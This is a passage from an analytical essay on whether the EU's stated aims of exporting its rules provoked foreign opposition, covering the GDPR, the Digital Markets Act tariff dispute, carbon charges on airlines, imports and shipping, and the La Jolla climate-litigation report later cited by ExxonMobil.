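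One clause in the leaked draft would have stopped companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign courts or agencies without a European authority's approval. The Commission removed it before publishing the proposal, and the *Financial Times* later reported that American lobbying had led to the removal. The lobbying then moved to the European Parliament, whose members proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. In early 2013 campaigners running a website called LobbyPlag showed that some amendments copied passages from papers by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce.

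In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed how the agency collected data, including from American internet companies. That October the parliamentary committee in charge restored a version of the deleted clause and voted to raise the maximum fine from the Commission's proposed 2 percent of turnover to 5 percent. The full Parliament backed the committee's text in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. Negotiations with governments later lowered the maximum to 4 percent.

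Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, use the GDPR to argue that high public attention weakens foreign companies' influence. EU institutions worry about their legitimacy when many people are watching, so they open the process to more groups, and campaigners can then use the foreign companies' power as an argument against them. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, apparently an earlier version of the study, tested the idea on five parts of the law, using leaked position papers from business groups. American firms had the least influence where attention was highest, and the money, expertise and political connections that usually help lobbyists counted against them there.

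This evidence comes from one law and one unusual scandal. Snowden's documents concerned American surveillance, so Europeans may have turned against American companies because of what they learned, and attention to a duller subject might not have had the same effect. Still, the finding complicates the advice to keep quiet. American lobbyists benefited from low visibility and were doing well until the summer of 2013. A sponsor whose voters already favour a rule may gain more from attention at home than it loses by alerting companies that have already been lobbying for a year and a half.

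### From privacy to platforms

By the time the GDPR applied, Europe was starting to regulate other parts of the technology business. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on. For example, it forbids them to favour their own services over rivals'. Both acts became law in 2022.

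While the DMA was still a bill, Andreas Schwab, the member steering it through the European Parliament, suggested that it should "unquestionably target only the five biggest US firms". The White House's National Security Council complained about the remark in an email dated June 9, 2021, according to The Irish Times' *US warns EU against ‘anti-American’ tech policies*. This case satisfies three of the five tests better than anything Reding said, because Schwab was a leading sponsor, he spoke before the vote, and a foreign government cited his words.

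The protest did not stop the bill, which set its thresholds by revenue, market value and number of users, without mentioning nationality. Opponents soon no longer needed Schwab's remark, because the list of designated gatekeepers supported the same conclusion. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from a Washington think tank critical of the law, points out that five of the seven gatekeepers are American. The others are China's ByteDance and Europe's Booking.com.

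American industry made the same complaint under President Biden. In March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and other trade associations urged the White House to confront Europe's "discriminatory digital regulatory agenda". The main change in 2025 was that the US government was willing to go further in confronting it.

### Speeches, tariffs and visas in 2025

At an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained that the GDPR left smaller firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. In Munich three days later, he accused European governments of retreating from free speech. On February 21, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations.

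In April the Commission imposed its first DMA fines, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. A White House spokesman called them a "novel form of economic extortion" and attacked "extraterritorial regulations" that target American companies, according to MLex's *US says EU’s malicious targeting of American firms* (2025). The dispute continued after a trade deal in July. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September in an ordinary antitrust case, and Trump threatened new tariffs. In December it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA. Days later the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the July deal contained language about not discriminating against American digital companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

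On December 16 Greer's office threatened to use every tool it had against European service companies, and named DHL, Siemens and Spotify among the possible targets. Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) adds that the threat extended to other countries that follow an "EU-style strategy".

A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. The most prominent was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the DSA. An American official cited a letter Breton had sent to Musk in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X, warning him of X's duties under the act. The Commission had distanced itself from the letter at the time. Breton was personally penalized for his words, but the letter was a warning to one company about one broadcast, which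 is much closer to enforcement than a claim to lead the world is.

Meanwhile, in November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would loosen parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, and delay parts of the AI Act. The AI amendments took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. American pressure only partly explains these changes. Crum notes that European companies and politicians had been sending the Commission similar signals, and a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had blamed heavy regulation for some of Europe's weak growth.

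### The dispute in 2026

American threats in 2026 relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which also contained Jackson's amendment. Section 301 lets the Trade Representative impose tariffs when a foreign practice burdens American commerce. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that the administration turned to Section 301 after the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

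Talks over the DMA began in the spring, and Greer described them as the first real ones. On July 23 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Greer replied the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). On July 24 Trump said the administration was launching an investigation into the fines, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). In its August summary, however, Covington still wrote only that the Trade Representative might open a case.

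In October the United States again warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the Commission enforced the DMA more gently, according to two unnamed people in a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), also citing POLITICO, reports that by late November some European leaders were ready to risk a fight with Trump over a digital tax. On December 1 Trump was threatening further tariffs on European goods, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026). The dispute also extended beyond technology. Gaveas's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026) describes American claims of industrial overcapacity in Europe, which the Commission rejected.

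### Fines, copying and boasts

American officials mostly complain about money. In his July statement, Greer compared Google's total fines with what member states pay into the EU budget. He also objected to two DMA decisions on Google's Android and search services, calling them forced technology transfer. He did not mention any European claim to set world standards. An opinion article for Fox News makes a similar case against privacy law, citing roughly $5 billion in data-privacy penalties on American companies.

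The timing suggests the same conclusion. Tariff threats or official protests followed the fines of April, September and December 2025 and July 2026, usually within days. The Council's boast about the AI Act in May 2024 drew no comparable response, although the American administration was friendlier then.

Digital services taxes offer a rough comparison. France has taken 3 percent of large technology companies' French digital revenue since 2019. The tax raises money in France and does not regulate how companies design anything, so it is hardly an attempt to set global rules. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne over the tax (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports a similar threat against EU countries that were only planning such taxes. The comparison is imperfect because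 the French tax was widely known by the initials of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which made its targets obvious. Still, it suggests that a European measure can provoke Washington without being meant to set global rules, as long as American companies pay.

Some opponents do object to the spread of European rules. ITIF devotes part of its report to the Brussels effect and complains that the DMA has inspired similar laws or bills in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Brazil. Portuese (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Aurelien Portuese*, warned a congressional subcommittee about foreign regulations modelled on the DMA. The Trade Representative's warning to countries with an "EU-style strategy" was presumably meant to discourage copying.

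These critics point to actual laws and bills in other countries. European boasts may have made them look harder, and Bradford's label gave them a convenient name for what they found, but a company with a large legal department would have noticed a new Japanese law about its app store anyway. The boasts probably matter most as supporting evidence, because American officials can quote European officials when arguing that Europe is reaching beyond its borders on purpose.

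### Imperialism or imitation

Critics call the Brussels effect regulatory imperialism because it leaves people outside Europe living under rules made by politicians they cannot vote out. The charge predates most of the boasting about digital rules. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headlined "Regulatory Imperialism" in 2007, five years before Bradford named the effect. The charge has force in the de facto case, where a company changes its product worldwide to satisfy Brussels. American customers then get the European version, and Congress has had no say.

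Defenders reply that other governments copy European law because they like it. Crum cites California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 law, both of which drew on the GDPR. Even ITIF quotes an assessment that much of the world understands American antitrust law and has rejected its current form. The Centre for European Reform attributes this copying to the quality of EU laws, the widely shared values behind them, and drafting that already has to suit many different countries.

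The spread of European privacy rules has been voluntary only in a qualified sense. Crum says that countries have been keen to meet the GDPR's standards to keep data flowing to and from the EU. The adequacy test gives them that reason whether or not they admire the law. California had no such motive, because the Commission was not offering it an adequacy decision, so its borrowing from the GDPR is better evidence of admiration.

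The Centre for European Reform still advises lawmakers to concentrate on writing good laws and stop trying to maximise their influence. It argues mainly that this ambition can make the laws worse. Lawmakers who are confident of their reach may set conditions that no foreign government could accept, or pass rules so annoying to users that companies apply them only in Europe. The think tank also worries about American retaliation, and says the EU must avoid singling out American firms or appearing to do so. Saying less about the ambition would help with appearances, but only a change in the rules or their enforcement could reduce any actual singling out. The October warning over steel tariffs was about enforcement.

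The AI Act will test whether a rule spreads better when its sponsors have advertised it as an export. Like the GDPR, it applies to foreign companies that sell into the EU, and its fines go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and more of these are in the United States than in any other country. But a company can mention a law as a risk without applying it to customers outside the EU. Crum expects the act to have less influence than the GDPR because its requirements are procedural and open-ended and regulators everywhere are still working out how to handle the technology. A foreign government copying the act in late 2026 would also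 have to choose between its original and postponed dates.

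## Climate: three carbon charges on foreign airlines, goods and ships

European officials boasted about the reach of their privacy law mostly in speeches, but when the European Union put a carbon charge on airlines in 2008, it wrote its hope of changing other countries' policies into the law. It later justified a charge on imported goods mainly as protecting its own climate policy, and it backed a worldwide charge on ships that would treat every country alike. The airline charge survives on flights within Europe, where foreign airlines also pay it. The charge on goods took effect in January 2026, but governments have blocked the shipping charge twice. These outcomes don't fit the idea that openly aiming to change other countries' policies caused most of the opposition, since the airline charge should then have fared worst and the shipping charge best.

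### The airline charge and its stated purpose

Under the EU emissions trading system, companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, and companies trade them, which puts a price on emissions. A 2008 law extended the system to aviation. From 2012 it covered every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, whichever airline operated it, and counted the emissions of the whole flight, including the part outside Europe.

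The EU acted after a long wait. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation body. In 2004 ICAO's members dropped plans for a new global emissions trading system but accepted that states could include international flights in their own schemes. In 2007 they urged each other not to charge foreign airlines without the consent of the airlines' governments, but European states formally reserved the right to do so.

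This history comes from the preamble to *Directive 2008/101/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which also sets out the law's purposes. The EU wanted to cut aviation emissions, and it included foreign airlines to avoid distorting competition. It also hoped the scheme would "serve as a model for the use of emissions trading worldwide", an objective the European Commission (2006) had already named when it proposed the law. The EU undertook to encourage other countries to take equivalent measures, and would consider adjusting the charge on flights from any country that did.

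The law therefore worked as a public, conditional threat. Foreign airlines would pay until their governments took comparable action, alone or through ICAO. Such a threat has to be public because governments cannot respond to a condition they do not know about.

### What one flight would have cost

Suppose a Chinese airline flew 300 passengers from Beijing to Frankfurt in early 2012 and burned 80 tonnes of fuel. A tonne of jet fuel releases about 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the airline needed 252 allowances. At roughly €8 each, they were worth €2,016. But airlines at first received 85 percent of the allowances free. If this airline got that share, it had to buy 38 allowances for about €300, or €1 per passenger. Without free allowances, the cost would have been less than €7 per passenger.

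*The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* (Vihma and van Asselt, 2014), a briefing paper for a Finnish foreign-policy institute, likewise put the cost at one or two euros per passenger on an overseas flight. Fast-growing airlines, including many Chinese ones, would have paid more because the free allowances depended on past traffic.

The same flight also shows why governments talked about sovereignty. If 1,000 of its 8,000 kilometres were in EU airspace, seven-eighths of the bill was for carbon dioxide released over Russia, China and other countries outside the EU. American airlines challenged the law partly on this ground and lost at the EU's Court of Justice in December 2011. Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser on the case, argued that the law had no extraterritorial reach because it did not tell pilots how to fly outside Europe. She said it used the whole flight only to calculate a bill,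 much as tax authorities take foreign income into account.

### Moscow, Washington and Beijing

The opposition became organised around the time the charge took effect. China and Russia issued a joint statement against it in September 2011. In February 2012, 23 countries signed a declaration in Moscow that the EU "must cease application" of the law to foreign airlines. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil and Russia. They also listed possible countermeasures:

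- a formal complaint under the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty
- laws forbidding their airlines to take part
- a review of the charge under World Trade Organization rules
- extra charges on European airlines
- a halt to talks on new routes for European airlines

Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Climate Change (Feb12/05)* (2012) reproduces the declaration and a Reuters report on the meeting. According to Reuters, the signatories had dropped a proposal to pressure other European industries by reopening trade agreements. The Commission called the threats hypothetical, and climate commissioner Connie Hedegaard asked on Twitter what the countries' "concrete, constructive alternative" was.

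Several governments did act. China barred its airlines from taking part without official approval, and India issued a similar instruction. China also held up orders for 55 planes from the European manufacturer Airbus. Russia refused new flight permits to Finnair. The US Congress passed, and President Obama signed, a bill that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. Vihma and van Asselt caution against attributing all of this to the carbon charge, because large aircraft orders are complicated and Russia had been in dispute with European countries over Siberian flight routes for years.

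The signatories in Moscow complained of unfair competition, of Europe's failure to answer earlier protests, and of harm to ICAO's work on emissions, but not of Europe's wish to serve as a model. Their main objection was that the EU had imposed the charge without asking them. ICAO's members had raised the same objection in 2007, more than a year before the directive became law. By then the Commission had published both its aim and the proposed charge, so it is unclear from the date alone which of them ICAO's members were reacting to.

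Hedegaard announced on November 12, 2012 that the EU would "stop the clock" and, for a year, apply the charge only to flights within Europe. The official reason was to help the talks at ICAO. But France and Germany were worried about Airbus, Britain was worried about London's role as a hub for Atlantic flights, and Congress was about to pass its bill, which it did the next day. Two weeks after the announcement, China Eastern Airlines ordered 60 Airbus planes.

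The Commission then tried to keep part of the charge by applying it only to the portion of each flight in European airspace. This would have cut the bill for the Beijing flight from about €300 to less than €40, but large member states rejected even that. ICAO's members had also voted by 97 to 39 in 2013 that no country should charge another's airlines without agreement. The majority included small developing countries that the EU had exempted, so money can hardly explain their votes.

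### Did the airline threat work?

According to Vihma and van Asselt, the EU's original carbon charge would have covered 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the reduced version covered 84 million.

It did get a global agreement in 2016, when ICAO's members adopted CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation. Airlines in the scheme buy offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere, to cover growth in their emissions above a baseline. That baseline is 85 percent of 2019 emissions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*.

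Even opponents credit Europe with a part in this. In *Europe and the ETS*, Owens Thomsen (2026) writes that Europe "can take credit for its role in making that happen." Owens Thomsen was writing for the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airline trade body that fought the 2012 charge. In a July 2026 statement, ICAO called Europe's role in building the consensus "instrumental". Both organizations were trying to persuade the EU to leave CORSIA alone, so they had a reason to praise Europe. They may also have been praising European negotiators rather than the earlier threat.

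The timing gives some support to the view that the EU's threat helped produce an agreement. ICAO had produced no binding measure in the fifteen years after Kyoto, then agreed on one within four years of the EU suspending its charge. Because the charge was only suspended, it could return if the talks failed. But the Moscow signatories had said that the charge was obstructing ICAO's work, and the timing also fits their account. Vihma and van Asselt, who supported the charge, doubted in 2014 that ICAO would agree on anything meaningful by 2016.

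The threat probably helped produce a deal, but one much weaker than the charge it replaced. Airlines can meet CORSIA's requirements without cutting their own emissions. Brazil, India and China had not joined by July 2026, according to GreenAir News.

### A narrower charge in 2026

EU law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough. It decided that ICAO had not, and on July 17 proposed to charge flights from Europe to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029. That circle includes Dubai and Istanbul but excludes all of the United States and the main Chinese airports. The Commission had considered covering every departing flight but met opposition, according to Lecca (2026), in *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*.

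The Commission argued for this charge on the grounds that airlines should pay their fair share and compete on equal terms. It did not present the charge as a model for the world. According to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026), the official reason for the limit is that passengers on these routes are the most likely to switch to connecting flights through airports outside Europe if the charge is set badly. The campaign group Opportunity Green thought the real reason was fear. It accused the Commission of having "given in to bullies" and pointed out that the circle includes North Africa, which has relatively little traffic with Europe.

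Critics raised the old objections despite the milder justification. ICAO said the charge would duplicate CORSIA, and IATA called it a repeat of "an historic error". The US Department of Transportation was "deeply concerned", even though the proposal exempts airline flights to the United States. The charge would cover private jets flying in either direction, so a few Americans would pay it.

The proposal also kept a conditional threat. The Commission will review CORSIA again in 2032. If the scheme works, the charge will shrink back to Europe and a few neighbours, and if not, the Commission may extend it to all departing flights, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). American officials may have been objecting to that possible extension or to the precedent, so the 2026 reaction only partly tests what happens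 when the EU talks less about influencing others.

### The levy on goods

The EU's levy on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, is supposed to prevent carbon leakage, which happens when a climate policy drives production to countries with weaker rules, so that emissions move abroad instead of falling.

If a European steelmaker emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and pays €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, each tonne of steel costs €150 more to make. If an Indian rival emits the same amount and pays nothing, European carmakers may switch to Indian steel. European steelworks could then close without any reduction in global emissions.

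The EU had long dealt with this by giving steelmakers and similar industries most of their allowances free, but that weakened their reason to cut emissions. The levy is meant to replace the free allowances. Once it is fully in force, the importer of the Indian steel would also pay €150. If the Indian mill had already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer could deduct €40 and pay €110. India's government therefore has an incentive to adopt a carbon price, whatever European officials say about their aims, because doing so would keep some of the money in India.

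The EU adopted the levy in 2023 for iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. It gave leakage as the main reason, but the first article of the law also mentions encouraging foreign producers to cut their emissions. Influencing foreigners is thus a secondary benefit of protecting a European policy. The EU put more emphasis on such influence in the airline law, where it presented its scheme as a model and offered to adjust it for countries that took similar steps.

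India, China and Russia objected anyway. In April 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the levy, the environment ministers of Brazil, South Africa, India and China jointly called such measures discriminatory. They argued that rich countries, which had caused most past emissions, were shifting the burden to poorer ones. The same month, President Xi Jinping told the leaders of France and Germany that climate policy should not become an excuse for trade barriers. India has since threatened retaliation and repeatedly brought up the levy in trade talks. Russia filed a formal complaint with the World Trade Organization in May 2025. By then European sanctions had cut off much of its steel trade with the EU, so it had less money at stake than in 2021, though it had more political reason to complain.

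The argument about leakage seems to have reassured none of these governments. They treated it as a cover for protectionism, the same suspicion developing countries had about American labour standards at Seattle. The suspicion had some basis, because preventing leakage partly means protecting European industry from cheaper competitors.

Some exporting countries have also moved towards carbon pricing. Turkey, which sells a large share of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading. Brazil passed one in December 2024, and India has been setting up a carbon market for its heavy industry. In 2025 China extended its national trading system from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. The levy was an obvious motive for Turkey. It is a weaker explanation for China's decision, because Chinese officials had planned to include those industries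 well before the EU adopted the levy. Adopting carbon pricing in response to the levy is an example of the de jure Brussels effect, driven by financial incentives and not necessarily by admiration for the EU's policy.

Importers have owed the levy since January 2026, but they do not start buying certificates to pay it until 2027. The bill is small at first because European producers still receive most of their allowances free, and importers get a matching reduction. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to slow the removal of free allowances for these industries and finish it in 2038, four years later than planned, which would benefit importers too. The EU had also promised the United States in 2025 to look for more flexibility in applying the levy.

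So the levy has survived for now, in a slower form. The stated justification may have helped by giving the EU a better legal defence and European steelmakers a reason to support the policy. No comparable group supported the aviation charge. European airlines disliked paying it, and Airbus risked losing orders if the EU insisted on charging flights to other continents.

Vihma and van Asselt made part of this argument in 2014, suggesting that large countries had fought the small airline charge so hard because it might set a precedent for carbon charges on imports. If they were right, those governments were responding to what the EU might do with its market and cared little about its official reason for a particular charge.

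### A global rule for ships

The third charge came from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping. In 2023 its members agreed to cut shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by about 2050. The Net-Zero Framework, the main plan for doing so, did not single out any country or group of countries, so a Greek ship and a Chinese ship burning the same fuel would have paid the same.

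The framework would set two limits on emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, one stricter than the other, and tighten both every year. Ships that missed both limits would pay the highest fees, ships that met only the looser one would pay less, and ships that met both would earn credits. By 2035 a midsize cargo ship on ordinary fuel might pay $1.5 million a year, raising its fuel costs by about 20 percent, according to an analysis by Columbia University researchers that Mongabay cites. The fees would bring in an estimated $11 billion to $13 billion a year, some of which would help developing countries switch to cleaner ships.

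IMO members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters voted against it. The American delegation had left the talks early and called the plan "blatantly unfair" in a note to the other delegations. Several Pacific island states, which had asked for a simple levy on all emissions, abstained because they thought the plan was too weak.

The framework was due for adoption in October. On October 10 the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation announced that they were considering sanctions, higher port fees and other penalties against countries that supported the framework. American officials also threatened tariffs and visa restrictions, and repeated the threats during the meeting in London. President Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and said the United States would not comply.

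On October 17 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the talks for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) lists China, India and Panama among the countries that had supported the framework in April but now voted for delay. Japan, Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, had also supported it but now abstained. Some Pacific states moved the other way and backed the framework as better than nothing.

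The two votes are not strictly comparable, because the second was procedural, more countries could take part, and a government could vote for a delay without opposing the plan. But the text had not changed since April, so neither its purpose nor its fees can explain why governments changed sides. The main change was in the threats the United States made against them.

### The second deferral

The mood was better when the talks resumed in 2026. After a spring session at which nearly 100 delegations spoke, the IMO described its committee as "back on track" towards consensus. It planned to resume the adoption meeting on December 4.

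That meeting did not take place. Most governments still supported the basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but the United States, Saudi Arabia and several others rejected any compulsory price on emissions. The American delegation proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the scheme would count liquefied natural gas, which the United States exports in large quantities, as an alternative fuel.

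Delegates approved an outline for a new text, which differs from the original in three main ways. It starts with a single emissions limit and splits it into two at an unspecified later date. It leaves the size of the cuts open. It also includes a proposal from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let shipping companies that miss their targets invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the common fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that companies could earn a return on these investments, so they might profit from missing their targets.

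The new rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiators will return to the text in April 2027. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a vote at the cost of unity would have made later work harder. He also said he had not foreseen how much the world would change after the process began (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Changes of government were among the developments that affected the work. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take "the fight elsewhere", including to the International Court of Justice.

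### Purpose, cost or politics

The stated purpose of each charge is a poor guide to how much opposition it met. The EU was most open about wanting to influence foreigners when it charged airlines, and it had to retreat. But the shipping rule targeted no particular country, and its opponents threatened its supporters with penalties at least as severe as those on the Moscow list. India and China also objected to the levy on goods, although the EU had justified it since 2019 as a way to prevent carbon leakage.

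Cost explains the opposition better in some cases than in others. Oil exporters had the clearest reason to fight the shipping rule, because ships that switch fuels buy less oil. India's steel exports help explain its objections to the border levy. But the airline charge would have cost about as much per passenger as a cup of coffee, and governments that agreed on little else united against it. The companies that would have paid the shipping fees also broadly wanted a global rule. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members control more than 80 percent of the world's merchant fleet, was disappointed by both delays.

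A carbon charge can affect a company and its government differently. A shipowner can pass on a fee that every competitor also pays, and mostly wants to know which fuel to order ships for. A government that exports oil has to absorb any fall in demand. Governments may also worry that accepting a small charge now will force them to accept more later, which is how Vihma and van Asselt explain the fight over airlines.

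The politics of the opposing governments explains the most, especially for the United States. It joined the consensus on the IMO's climate strategy in 2023, under President Biden, but two years later, under President Trump, it was threatening supporters of the resulting plan. The change of president is only part of the explanation, because President Obama favoured action on climate change and still signed the law to shield American airlines from the European charge. American governments of both parties seem to resist foreign charges on American companies, and the Trump administration extended that resistance to a charge set by an international body.

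The result also depended heavily on the opponents' power. China could delay orders from Airbus, and the United States could threaten a small country's exports and its officials' visas. The EU has slowed and softened its border levy, but no comparable threat has yet made the EU drop it. Opponents with that kind of power can defeat a rule even if its sponsors have said nothing provocative.

These comparisons cannot rule out that the EU's announced aim had a smaller effect. The airline law combined that aim with a charge that no foreign government had agreed to, and there was no version with only the charge to compare it with. The announcement may have strengthened the suspicion that other charges would follow. But foreign governments could have inferred that from the size of the European market, and the EU's habit of retreating under pressure probably contributed more to their opposition than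 the law's preamble did.

A fourth charge comes closer to providing the missing comparison. Since 2024 the EU's trading system has covered large ships, including half the emissions from voyages between European and foreign ports. Much of that carbon dioxide is released far from Europe, as it was on the flight from Beijing, and foreign companies must pay for it. The EU also said openly that it would review the charge if the IMO agreed on a global price. Some governments and shipowners complained, but no coalition as large as the one at the Moscow meeting formed against it. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that shipowners now argue they will face a patchwork of regional rules without a global one. In 2008 the EU hoped its airline charge would make foreign governments see the same problem.

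## Climate lawsuits: an advocates' strategy report used against them

European governments had to publish their carbon charges, but private campaigners can usually keep their plans private. In October 2012, two American organizations, the Union of Concerned Scientists (a campaign group) and the Climate Accountability Institute (a small research body), chose to publish a report on suing fossil-fuel companies the way earlier campaigners had sued tobacco companies. ExxonMobil later quoted the report in court as evidence of a conspiracy. Most of the companies were American, so the case offers little evidence about the effect of stating a foreign target. It does allow a comparison between publishing a plan and having one leak, because some of the same people held a private meeting in 2016 whose agenda leaked.

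### What the La Jolla report proposed

In June 2012, about two dozen scientists, lawyers and public opinion experts met for two days in La Jolla, California. *Establishing Accountability for Climate Change Damages* (Shulman 2012) summarizes their discussion, which began with why cigarette companies started losing in court after winning for four decades. The science had barely changed. The difference was that juries had seen the companies' own papers. One lawsuit in Minnesota uncovered about 35 million pages.

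The participants did not vote on a plan, but their proposals fit together as a theory of change:

1. **Get the companies' internal documents.** Lawsuits could force their release, and so could congressional hearings or subpoenas from a state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer. One sympathetic attorney general might be enough.
2. **Move the argument from science to honesty.** Papers showing that companies knew of the danger and denied it could support a conspiracy claim, perhaps under RICO, the racketeering law that the Justice Department had used against tobacco.
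3. **Sue over damage to particular places.** Matt Pawa, a lawyer at the workshop, was already suing ExxonMobil and other companies for Kivalina, an Alaskan village that coastal flooding was destroying.
4. **Tie the damage to particular companies.** Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute was calculating how much of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere came from each large producer's fuel.
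5. **Give the public a story.** It would be about deception and would make people angry.

The pressure was supposed to bring the industry round, eventually, to supporting climate laws.

Some participants worried that a lost case would set a bad precedent or draw the attention of "hostile legislators". Daniel Yankelovich, an expert on public opinion, thought that a more adversarial debate would close more minds. Stanton Glantz, a veteran of the tobacco fight, replied that he could not think of any tobacco lawsuit that had backfired.

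The organizers never really explained why they published the discussions. In the preface they wrote only that they were "pleased to share" them. But the plan depended on people who had not been at La Jolla, including plaintiffs, law firms and at least one attorney general, and a free report was a cheap way to reach them.

### From publication to subpoenas

The report seems to have attracted little hostile attention for three years. In November 2015, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed ExxonMobil over what it had told investors and the public about climate change. That month Bergkamp (2015), in *Accountability for Climate Change Damages*, called the report a "disturbing account" of a movement trying to manipulate public opinion. The timing suggests that critics were reacting to the subpoena and used the report to explain it.

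Pawa attended the private meeting, held in January 2016 at the offices of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had helped pay for journalism about ExxonMobil's early climate research. According to ExxonMobil's *Verified Petition for Pre-Suit Depositions* (2018), the draft agenda listed goals for a campaign against the company, including to convince the public that it was "a corrupt institution" and to "delegitimize" it as a political actor. The group also discussed which legal routes had the best prospects for winning, getting documents and "creating scandal". The *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative news site, published the story in April, with "secret coordination effort" in its headline.

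On March 29, between the meeting and the leak, Schneiderman and other attorneys general held a press conference with former Vice President Al Gore. Maura Healey of Massachusetts announced that she was investigating ExxonMobil too. Pawa and Peter Frumhoff, an organizer of the La Jolla workshop, had briefed the attorneys general beforehand. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter asked Pawa about it, someone in Schneiderman's office asked him not to confirm that he had been there.

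### The House committee

In May 2016 Republicans on the House science committee wrote to the attorneys general and campaign groups, tracing the investigations to the 2012 workshop. In July the committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, subpoenaed Schneiderman, Healey and eight organizations, including both publishers of the La Jolla report and Pawa's law firm. They refused to hand over their communications, and the committee never went to court to enforce the subpoenas.

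The subpoenas had little legal effect, although the groups had to pay lawyers to answer them. ExxonMobil later cited the committee's criticism in its suit against the attorneys general. The judge gave it no weight, reasoning that if criticism from the other political party could discredit an investigation, state law enforcement would stop.

### The suit against the attorneys general

ExxonMobil sued Healey in a federal court in Texas in June 2016 and later added Schneiderman as a defendant. It argued that they were violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions on climate policy, and it asked the court to stop their investigations. The judge, Ed Kinkeade, voiced concern that the attorneys general were trying to silence people who disagreed with them, but he transferred the case to New York.

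The company lost there. Caproni (2018), in *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey*, dismissed the suit as resting on "extremely thin allegations and speculative inferences". She wrote that to link the La Jolla workshop to an unconstitutional investigation, a court would have to infer that the activists knew the investigations were baseless, and then that the attorneys general shared their purpose. ExxonMobil had offered no facts to support either inference, and it had not alleged that either attorney general attended the workshop or the January 2016 meeting. At most, the meetings showed that activists expected the company's documents to help their publicity, which is compatible with sincerely believing that the company had committed fraud.

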